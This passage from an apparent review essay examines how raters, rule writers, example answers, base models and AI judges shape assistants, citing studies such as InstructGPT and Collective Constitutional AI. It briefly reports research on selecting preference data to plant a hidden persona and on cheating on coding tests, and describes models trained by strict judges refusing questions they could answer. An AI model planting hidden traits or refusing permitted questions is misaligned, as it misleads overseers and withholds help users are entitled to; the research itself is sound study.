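The DPO stage may exaggerate the differences between people, because it rewards a model for differing from the other annotators. Ordinary preference data wouldn't do that. But SFT alone, which has no such reward, produced nearly the same results for groups of answers. Run-to-run variation is also an unlikely explanation, since chance might make two adapters differ but would rarely make each one resemble the person it was trained to imitate. Repeat runs would still help measure how much the adapters differ.

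Chen and colleagues also tried a single shared adapter that received each annotator's ID. It separated the annotators much less well than individual adapters did, despite learning from everyone's data. The personalised model in PRISM-X also shared most of its parameters between people, so this result makes it more plausible that its personal component was too small to show some real differences. However, labelling sentences is a very different task from holding a conversation.

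The annotators here wrote the explanations that the models learned from, so they were closer to demonstrators than to raters. A written answer reflects its writer's vocabulary, sentence length and way of reasoning, so an individual's example answers might shape an assistant much more than the same number of ratings would.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained separate assistants, each on one person's feedback, and repeated the training runs. Research on personalisation comes close but usually addresses a different question. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, an October 2026 paper, gives each participant a private adapter on top of a shared model. It reports how well training went and how accurately each model predicted its participant's preferences, but not how differently the models behaved.

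In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Personalised models changed how participants sought advice and shared information. But these models were personalised by giving them remembered conversations or survey answers as text, so no model was trained on participants' feedback.

Training on different artificial preferences can produce very different models from the same starting point. *The Value Axis*, a 2026 paper, used DPO to train 50 adapters for one model, each to prefer a different randomly chosen item, such as a bolt cutter. Before training, the model picked the target item from four or five options 27% of the time. Afterwards, the adapters picked their own items 88% of the time on average, even alongside alternatives that had not appeared in training. Real trainers are far less single-minded. We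 could expect so large an effect from Dora only if she preferred caution on many different questions, almost as reliably as the bolt cutter was preferred in its adapter's training data.

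## What can outweigh the trainers' preferences?

Even a trainer who always preferred caution might have little effect on an assistant. The base model already tends toward certain behaviors, SFT adds other tendencies, and raters can only choose between the replies they are shown. These influences can make Dora's assistant similar to Felix's, or make two assistants that Dora trained differ from each other.

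### The base model's own leanings

Developers build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. An earlier study used this method on two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom".

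To measure the difference more carefully, they wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and compared the scores of 263 words from a psychological dictionary. The words concerned either individual achievement (agency words, such as "success" and "capability") or relationships (communion words, such as "love" and "friends"). For the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing.

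The effect size was 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart, and two bell curves that far apart overlap by more than 80%. Llama's preference for agency was also only relative to Gemma's. Among the ten highest-scoring answers from the whole shared vocabulary, Llama-based reward models had more communion words (3.67 on average) than agency words (2.33). Gemma-based ones had 5 communion words and no agency words.

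Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to these words after learning to predict text, before any rater was involved.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical preference pairs and settings. The starting versions had already been through Meta's and Google's own alignment training, so they weren't strictly base models. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. More data helped, and the researchers estimate that it took about 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap. At one pair a minute, eight hours a day, Dora would need over 200 working days to judge 100,000 pairs. Even that many didn't close the gap between either of these models and reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen,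 which favoured communion more strongly than Gemma did.

A clear gap also remained in Llama and Gemma reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences. Their special training method preserves a model's ability to generate text and may also have preserved its leanings, so ordinary training on that many preferences might not leave the same gap.

One-word answers are a narrow test, and Christian and colleagues didn't use their reward models to train assistants. But Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They tracked language models through reinforcement learning using a psychological model of polite speech, which estimates how a speaker weighs competing goals. The language models' values shifted most early in training, and the choice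 of base model and pretraining data had more persistent effects than the choice of feedback dataset or training method. Changing the dataset usually changes the prompts and replies as well as the raters, so I expect changing only the raters to matter even less.

If Dora and Felix both start from Llama, their models inherit the same leanings, which can hide the difference between the trainers' preferences without removing it. This happens when the leaning is strong and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, β, is also strong. With the neutral starting model in the earlier calculation, their models differed by 30 percentage points at β = 1. If the starting model instead answers directly only 1% of the time, Felix's model answers directly 2.3% of the time at β = 1 and Dora's 0.7%, a difference a user would hardly notice. At β = 0.1, the figures are 98% and 0.02%.

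### Example answers come before comparisons

SFT changes the starting model before any rater compares replies. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (*Value Drifts*, 2025) tracked models' opinions through SFT and the preference training that follows. They took 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, from the PRISM conversations and had each model answer every question five times at regular points in training. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

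Fine-tuning one small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, raised its average probability of staying neutral on immigration by 0.38. Nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model, raised neutrality by only 0.01 and support for immigration by 0.15.

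The example answers showed the same pattern. Of those related to the test topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Most of the neutral WildChat answers that the researchers examined more closely were refusals, not balanced discussions. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so the WildChat model probably learned its neutrality on immigration from GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid the subject. If Dora and Felix then compared pairs of this model's replies, often neither reply would answer the question.

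Preference optimisation changed the models' opinions less. Bhatia and colleagues used two common preference datasets and three training methods: DPO, proximal policy optimisation (PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF) and SimPO (a relative of DPO with no penalty for moving away from the starting model). On the three topics with detailed figures (abortion, immigration and climate change), training on one dataset, UltraFeedback, changed the probability of any stance by at most 0.13 with DPO, 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. The paper calls these changes minimal, which seems too strong for 0.27. UltraFeedback's preferences came from an AI model, but opinions on abortion were similarly stable after training on the other dataset, HH-RLHF, which contains human judgments.

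Some evidence suggests that SFT matters as much in far larger models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2026 that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only SFT after pretraining scored much like the finished products on safety tests. The tests covered moral dilemmas, harmful requests, unnecessary refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The team warns that this may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. If it holds more widely, a person who writes or selects example answers could affect an assistant's safety more than a rater who compares replies later.

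However, that influence may be hard to control. In a follow-up post, Google DeepMind's team reported that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the SFT data often did surprisingly little to remove the trait from the model. Deleting Dora's most cautious answers might therefore leave much of her caution in the model.

### Choosing between similar replies

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effect of preference optimisation to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected replies usually took nearly the same stance. The replies differed mainly in length, tone or writing style, so the raters' choices contained little information about their opinions.

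For example, suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply reassures the user that healing takes time, and the other suggests talking to a friend. Suppose also that a mention of faith adds 2 to a reply's reward for Dora and subtracts 2 for Felix, while a practical suggestion adds 1 for both. Neither reply mentions faith, so the suggestion to talk to a friend scores 1 higher for both, and each picks it 73% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula.

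A reward model trained on these choices can learn that people like practical suggestions, but it can't learn how much weight to give faith, because any weight fits the data equally well. Collecting a million more judgments of the same two replies wouldn't help. If the developer replaced the first reply with one offering spiritual comfort, Dora would pick the new reply 73% of the time and Felix 5%. Their choices could then train different models, even though their preferences were the same as before.

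The example, without the numbers, comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind *GUIDE*. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans, and chose between four replies to each. The researchers had prepared three of the replies, two expressing opposite values and one balanced. The fourth was a Llama model's usual answer.

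The analysis used two value scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put individual autonomy first. Dora and Felix's disagreement about the bakery falls roughly along the second scale.

People's scores spread widely around the middle of both scales in every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their replies fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores. The models leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional replies in Hindi.

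The survey may exaggerate how much people's values vary. Each score rests on only about seven choices, if the requests were evenly divided between the scales. Someone who picked at random among the three prepared replies would also get a score near the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the spread could be momentary noise. Any such exaggeration wouldn't affect the finding that the models' replies lack variety. When the researchers sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time, and at least one expressed traditional values 15% of the time. Making the models choose words more randomly didn't reliably increase the variety.

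### Widening the choice

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, which makes a reply less likely to appear in a set that already contains a similar one. They implemented it by asking one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one survival reply rose from 30% to 53%, and the share with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, although the instruction named neither value.

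They then tested whether this helped models learn. An AI judge acted as the trainer and always chose the reply closer to one target value, such as tradition. The researchers trained Llama models on its choices between three kinds of replies to the PRISM prompts: ordinary samples from one model, the original PRISM replies from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from one model. The same judge then compared each trained model's replies with those of the model it started from.

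With either kind of ordinary reply, the trained models won only slightly more often than chance. With the more varied replies, the models won about 70% to 90% of the time, whether the researchers used SFT, DPO or GRPO. The judge made some mistakes under all three conditions, so they are unlikely to explain the improvement. A trainer with one fixed goal had failed to teach it with the ordinary replies only because those replies differed too little from one another.

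Zhang and colleagues used the new sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. For the opening message of each conversation, raters saw three deliberately varied replies and one ordinary reply. The typical rater made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it much easier to see how individuals differ when they judge the same replies.

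Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, compared what the two datasets can measure. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired replies, had a language model describe each one, and checked which differences predicted raters' choices after accounting for length. PRISM's replies differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. For example, refusing to give a personal opinion on a controversial subject lowered a reply's chance of being chosen by 14 percentage points. Community Alignment's replies differed more in content and values, and emphasising sustainability lowered a reply's chance of being chosen by 34 points.

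Both projects asked people to start conversations about values, so the contrast probably comes from how the researchers produced the replies. This may also help explain why personalisation added so little in PRISM-X. If most pairs offered a choice between answering and declining to answer, people's choices would reveal little about which answer they wanted. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues predicted individual raters' choices better by learning, from only a few examples per person, how much each rater cared about particular features.

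The replies on offer don't always limit what a model can learn. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a 2026 paper, describes a way to select examples from an ordinary preference dataset so that a model trained on them adopts a preference or persona that no single example reveals. Some models answered in a language that didn't appear in the data. An algorithm picked the examples to produce these effects, and it is unclear whether a rater's ordinary choices could have a similar effect by accident.

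### When the replies disagree

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then made two versions of the dataset with the same replies. The supporting reply was always preferred in the first version, and the labels were reversed in the second. This is like having two trainers with opposite views judge the same pairs consistently.

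The small Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat was almost entirely neutral on abortion before DPO. DPO raised its probability of supporting abortion by 0.84 with one set of labels, and its probability of opposing abortion by 0.90 with the other. On immigration, the increases were 0.53 and 0.46. The neutrality the model learned from its example answers was therefore not permanent, even though training on ordinary preference data had barely changed it.

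The training method also mattered. PPO changed no stance on any topic by more than 0.14, and SimPO's effects mostly fell between those of PPO and DPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes. But they also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO, which could explain much of the difference. PPO may also have had less effect because it learns from the model's own replies, and a model that almost always stays neutral rarely produces an opinionated reply for the reward model to score highly.

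These results fit the amplification that Liu and colleagues found with opposing survey answers. In both experiments, the answers always differed on the question at issue, and the simulated trainers were perfectly consistent. The replies in Ali and colleagues' study also varied, but raters within each group often disagreed, and the resulting models differed by only a few points.

Dora and Felix would probably fall in between. Each is more consistent than a large group, but neither would choose the same way every time. Their models would differ most if they judged pairs in which one reply led with the savings and the other with the bakery. An experimenter who wrote such pairs would probably find a larger trainer effect than a company that had the same two people judge its assistant's usual replies.

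## Does it matter who writes the instructions and picks the trainers?

Raters usually apply rules that someone else wrote. If a company tells Dora and Felix to mark down career advice that ignores the user's savings, and both do, their choices will be much more alike. The company could also hire only people who already agree with it. In both cases, whoever writes the instructions or picks the raters may influence the assistant more than Dora or Felix does, even without ever comparing two replies.

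### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is unusually open about who guided the training of InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3 before it released ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked replies. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

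OpenAI's researchers screened applicants with a four-part test. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked replies, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Applicants then wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, applicants named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to assemble a team that covered many of them. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgments and a writing score of 6, but made the final selection subjectively.

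The researchers acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They added that the preferences of the contractors and of the customers who wrote many of the prompts mattered too.

The researchers also changed the instructions during the project, telling raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. Dora could therefore have preferred one reply during training and the other during testing, even if her opinion of both replies stayed the same.

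Even detailed rules left room for judgment. The final instructions let raters favour a much more helpful reply that was slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as loan applications or medical advice. The examples didn't include quitting a job to open a bakery. Dora would presumably call that high-stakes and Felix wouldn't, so both could follow the rule and still choose different replies.

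One instruction to raters may have made InstructGPT more likely to hedge. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this kind of hedging came partly from their telling raters to reward humility about what one knows. They didn't test this by training a second model under different instructions, and they called for more research on how instructions affect both the data and the model.

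### Predicting other raters

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predicted the choices of raters who had supplied none of their training data. They split the raters into five groups, trained models on data from four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth, using three random seeds. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6% by raters in the group left out.

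That is a small drop, and 72.4% is close to the best one could expect, since the raters agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. The reward models evidently learned mostly what the raters had in common. But all the raters had passed the same test and worked from the same instructions, so shared rules could explain this just as well as shared taste. Each reward model also learned from roughly 30 people, which would have hidden most individual habits.

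The researchers also hired new raters who had not taken the screening test or contributed training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened raters did, so there is no sign that screening made the team more uniform.

GPT-3 was easy to beat, though, because it often failed to follow the user's instructions at all. Dora and Felix would both prefer almost any advice about the bakery to a string of invented forum posts. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they still needed to study requests where people disagree about what the model should do.

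### What a disagreement means

In Coyne's classification, raters can serve as an extension of the designers, supply independent evidence, or have authority of their own. InstructGPT's raters mainly had the first role. A disagreement between Dora and Felix means something different in each role.

| The rater's role | What the split means | How the company could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | At least one of them has misread what the designers want | Ask the designers |
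| Give evidence about a fact | At least one of them is mistaken | Consult an expert or more raters |
| Give evidence about a community's views | The community may be divided | Ask a representative sample and record the proportions |
| Decide with authority | They want different things, and neither has made an error | Use a fair procedure, such as a vote among representative raters |

Majority voting works well for questions of fact. If three raters each have a 70% chance of being right about a tax rule, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 78% of the time. But majority voting does damage when the company wants to know what a community thinks. If 60% of people want the bakery reply to start with the savings, and the company records only "savings first", it loses the views of the other 40%, and training can't recover them.

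Authority is the hardest role to fill. Coyne doesn't think a lone paid rater has any, but a group could if the developer chose its members randomly or representatively and agreed to be bound by their decisions.

Coyne recommends choosing the trainers' role separately for each kind of question. Checking a medicine dose calls for evidence from people who know the correct dose. A company can reasonably set its product's tone, while Coyne would give the public authority over politically controversial subjects. The bakery reply raises several of these questions at once, because it may involve tax rules, tone and how hard to press an adult who wants to take a risk. Rating each separately would be clearer than making one overall choice, but Coyne acknowledges that someone would still have to decide how much each rating counts.

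Few projects have given raters instructions this explicit. InstructGPT's raters had to judge whether replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could have taken this to mean by OpenAI's standards, their own or the community's. Some of their disagreement may therefore have come from interpreting the instruction differently. In a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. Both companies recorded which reply a rater preferred, but their raters had judged the replies by different criteria.

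### One model with the public's rules, one with the company's

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) directly tested how the choice of rule writers affects a model. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model judges replies by a list of written principles called a constitution. Their Standard model used Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which a small group of developers had compiled. Their Public model used principles from 1,002 US adults, a sample balanced by age, gender, income and region.

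The participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training could not satisfy, which left 275. An algorithm sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the share of the larger group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the smaller group that did.

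Suppose 98% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group support a statement. It would win an ordinary vote with about 78%, but it would score only 0.39. The cutoff was 0.723, so every accepted statement had estimated support from at least 72.3% of each group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, calls the process a kind of majority rule. That is partly fair, because people outnumbered within their own group still lost, but a bare majority was not enough, and the rule favoured principles that hardly anyone would dispute.

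The researchers kept much of the control. They supplied 21 statements to start the voting, merged similar ones and reworded the winners as instructions to an AI judge. They also set the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public constitution emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

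Everything else in training was the same, including the starting data, the human feedback on helpfulness, the prompts, the number of steps and the random seeds. On most tests the two models were nearly indistinguishable.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
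| Harm, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use Elo scores, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into points. The 22-point gap in the last row was only just statistically significant, and it means raters would choose one model over the other about 53 times in 100. The paper labels this score "harmfulness" in its table but "harmlessness" in its text, so it is unclear which model did better.

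The clearest difference was in social bias. The test used questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying text, and checked whether the model relied on a stereotype. The Public model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be due to the principles on accessibility. But they didn't directly measure whether either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing constitutions, noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely models trained on them follow any particular principle.

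Neither model leaned further towards liberals or conservatives than the other on political questions. The Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every political group than the Standard model's were, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. However, it was more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. For example, it explained at length why scientists accept that the moon landing happened, whereas the Standard model refused to say whether the landing was faked. Huang and colleagues wrote some of these prompts to bring out differences between the models, so the examples don't show how often users would notice any.

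The study trained only one model on each constitution. The nine improvements may not be independent evidence, because a single chance difference between the two training runs could have lowered all nine scores. Using the same random seeds removes some of that chance variation, but only repeat runs with other seeds could show how much remains. The study also used only one constitution from each group. Another thousand Americans or another group of Anthropic employees might have written different principles, so the result compares two particular documents more than it compares the public with developers.

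### How OpenAI revises its rules

OpenAI has also consulted the public, but about rules it had already written. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

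The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data about human preferences, so it might have ranked many of the replies as people did even without the Spec. Having the same model rank the replies without the Spec would help show how much of the agreement came from the Spec.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI accepted a change on political content for broad audiences, rejected one that would have allowed political content tailored to particular audiences, and postponed a decision on erotica. Reviewers also weighed risks that participants had not considered, such as large-scale manipulation.

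In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence about public opinion and OpenAI kept the authority to decide. Coyne worries about companies that blur this distinction, because people who never controlled an assistant then seem responsible for its mistakes. OpenAI disclosed its internal review and named legitimacy as a limitation of the project. It did not ask participants to approve the final proposals. Its results concern rankings and wording, so they don't show whether the changes altered any model's behaviour.

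Besides reorganising the Spec around five values and cutting guidance on style, the October 2026 revision added a section on using context, including earlier conversations and stored memories, to work out what a person wants, as Newsroom America reports. An assistant that remembered the would-be baker's two children could take them into account without being asked. New default rules cover respecting social norms and supporting people's ability to make their own choices. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the limits within which businesses, and then users, can direct the model.

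In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the Spec line by line and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. If that is right, difficult cases still depend heavily on whoever judges the replies. New rules can also take time to affect how models behave. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, its current models did not yet fully reflect the revised Spec.

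### The companies that recruit raters

AI developers often recruit the people who apply the rules through another company. OpenAI found InstructGPT's contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. *Collective Constitutional AI* used US-based raters from Surge AI, another data company, to compare the finished models. They earned at least $15.50 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time.

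Recruiters can limit a developer's choice of people. Huang and colleagues recruited the 1,002 members of the public through PureSpectrum, a survey company, and could not balance the sample by race because PureSpectrum's tools didn't track it. Two recruiters might also send a developer quite different applicants for the same job, even if every applicant took the same test. The InstructGPT experiment with new raters couldn't detect such a difference, because the new raters came from the same recruiters as the old ones.

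### Why released models can't answer the question

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers around the world have begun to publish documents like the Model Spec. Comparing two companies' assistants does not by itself show that these documents, or the people behind them, caused the differences. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

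But the companies' rules are only one of many things that differ. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) describe a model's outlook as building up in layers. The first layer is the text the model initially learned from, followed by tuning, the instructions of the business that deploys it and the conversation itself, and two companies' assistants can differ in every layer.

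Suppose one company's assistant starts with the savings in 70% of its replies about the bakery and another's does so in 40%. The companies' rules might account for the whole 30-point gap, or the base models might create a 45-point gap that the raters reduce by 15 points. The replies would look the same in either case. To separate the effects of the base model, example answers, rules and raters, a researcher could need as many as 16 models, covering every combination of two versions of each, and the released assistants provide only two of these.

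Adding more companies is of limited help, because a company's rules and its choice of raters tend to be correlated. A company that writes cautious rules will probably also test its raters on those rules and hire the ones who apply them cautiously.

Models from the same company can also be hard to compare. Huang and colleagues tested Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial Anthropic model with the same size, design and starting data as their two experimental models. The Public model was less biased than Claude Instant in six of the nine categories. They did not treat this as a controlled comparison, because features added to Claude Instant for the product could have affected its answers.

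## What changes when an AI model does the judging?

The developer gives an AI judge the user's question, the assistant's reply and instructions for judging. The judge returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict, which the training program can use directly as the reward, without a separate reward model. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) called their judges up to 30,720 times per training run, and each run took about three hours on one chip. A human rater giving one verdict a minute would need 64 eight-hour days to give that many. Researchers can therefore swap the AI judge and repeat the training many times, which is rarely practical with human raters.

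An AI judge's errors are also more systematic than a group of people's. People's mistakes vary from rater to rater and day to day, but an AI judge applies the same parameters and instructions to every reply, so if it misjudges one, it will probably misjudge similar ones. The order of the replies or randomness in generating the verdict can still change the result. But training on its verdicts is more like having Dora judge the whole dataset, with unusual consistency, than like hiring a mixed group of raters.

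### Twelve verdicts about capitals

Yue and Vance trained a small Llama model and a small Qwen model to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. They completed 814 runs with different judges, including an answer key, five AI models about the same size as the trained ones, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders whose errors the researchers chose.

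The smaller AI judges were often too lenient at first. One built on Qwen accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, and the models it trained learned to answer almost everything. Yue and Vance made the judges stricter by raising the probability of correctness they required to accept an answer. At the strictest setting, the Qwen judge required a probability above 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, a correct answer to which it gave a probability of 0.96.

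Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 correctly, and the strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. Yue and Vance then tested Llama on former states that had not appeared in training, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. It now replied "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 capitals it could name before training, though it still answered almost every question about present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so the information was still in the model.

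To check that the twelve verdicts were responsible, the researchers took the judge's rejections from a milder setting and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers, accepting all of them in one version and rejecting all of them in the other. They trained three Llama models on each version. The models refused an average of 5% of the questions about former-state capitals when the twelve answers were accepted (range 0% to 13%) and 90% when they were rejected (range 79% to 100%). Run-to-run variation is very unlikely to explain a difference this large.

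The trained models also distinguished more sharply between former and present-day states than their judges did. A judge built on OLMo rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The models trained on its judgments refused 89% of the time for former states and 5% for present-day ones. Training models on Democrats' and Republicans' survey answers produced a similar amplification.

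### Patterns spread, single verdicts don't

Verdicts on single answers had little effect beyond the training questions. When a lenient judge accepted a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question. On training questions, a judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points.

Correct knowledge carried over just as poorly. Some models had no judge during training and were rewarded for giving the answer that most of their own earlier attempts agreed on. Models trained by the answer key or by Claude Sonnet 5.5 corrected about one more answer per hundred new questions than these models did. A judge can only reward answers that the model already gives, and it can't help when the model later gets a new question. The model can then apply what it learned only if it recognises something familiar,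 such as a question about a country that no longer exists.

Yue and Vance compared several kinds of error by dividing their effect on new questions by their effect on training questions.

| What the grader did | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers chosen by an arbitrary rule | 1% |
| Rejected a random half of the questions of each type | 4% |
| Favoured particular wrong answers that other judges did not | 9% |
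| Rejected correct answers as a strict AI judge would | 17–27% |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejected most correct answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

Grading errors that fall on every kind of question can still do harm if they all push the model the same way. On one set of questions, grading against an answer key rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers, across every kind of question, because their wording didn't match the key's. Llama learned to refuse 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen models replied "I don't know" to everything. That reply always earned 0.5, so frequent rejections made it safer than answering.

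A developer who looked only at the total number of refusals could easily miss a pattern like the one with capitals. Models trained by strict judges refused 25.5 questions per hundred that they could have answered, while models trained with equally strict but random rejections refused 26.6. But the judges had concentrated the refusals on certain subjects.

Suppose Dora is even-handed about most businesses but rejects every encouraging reply about cafés and bakeries. A dozen such choices among hundreds might teach an assistant to discourage anyone who wants to open a café or bakery, even if it remained as encouraging on average as Felix's assistant. Nobody has shown this for advice. Yue and Vance tested only short factual answers. They also looked at how AI judges rated replies to open-ended requests, but the mistaken rejections did not cluster by category, so they had no pattern to test and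 trained no model on that task.

### Same rubric, different judge

In other experiments, every judge used the same rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good reply to a particular question. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small Qwen base model on medical and scientific questions and changed only the judge. (They are neither the Liu and colleagues who wrote the RLHF survey nor the ones who mixed the answers of Democrats and Republicans.)

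On a medical test, the base model scored 0.257 out of 1. After training, it scored between 0.296 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge and 0.339 with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The worst judge therefore produced about half the improvement of the best. On a science test, scores after training ranged from 0.345 to 0.406. DeepSeek-V3.1 was nearly the best judge for medicine but the worst for science, which suggests that no single ranking of judges holds across subjects.

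The choice of judge also affected the length of replies. When the researchers limited replies to about 4,000 characters, 4% of the model's replies reached the limit before training, compared with 16% after training with Gemini as judge and 97% with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report much smaller differences. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues behind Community Alignment.) They trained a larger Qwen model, which had already gone through SFT, with three judges that applied the same rubrics.

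| Judge during training | Difficult requests | Creative writing | Chinese legal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The three trained models never differed by more than 1.9 points on any test, but training raised the scores by only 1.8 to 5.7 points. The gap between the best and worst judge was 45% of the largest improvement on difficult requests, 37% on creative writing and 26% on legal tasks, compared with 52% on Liu and colleagues' medical test. The two studies therefore disagree less when the gap is measured relative to the improvement from training than when it is measured in raw scores.

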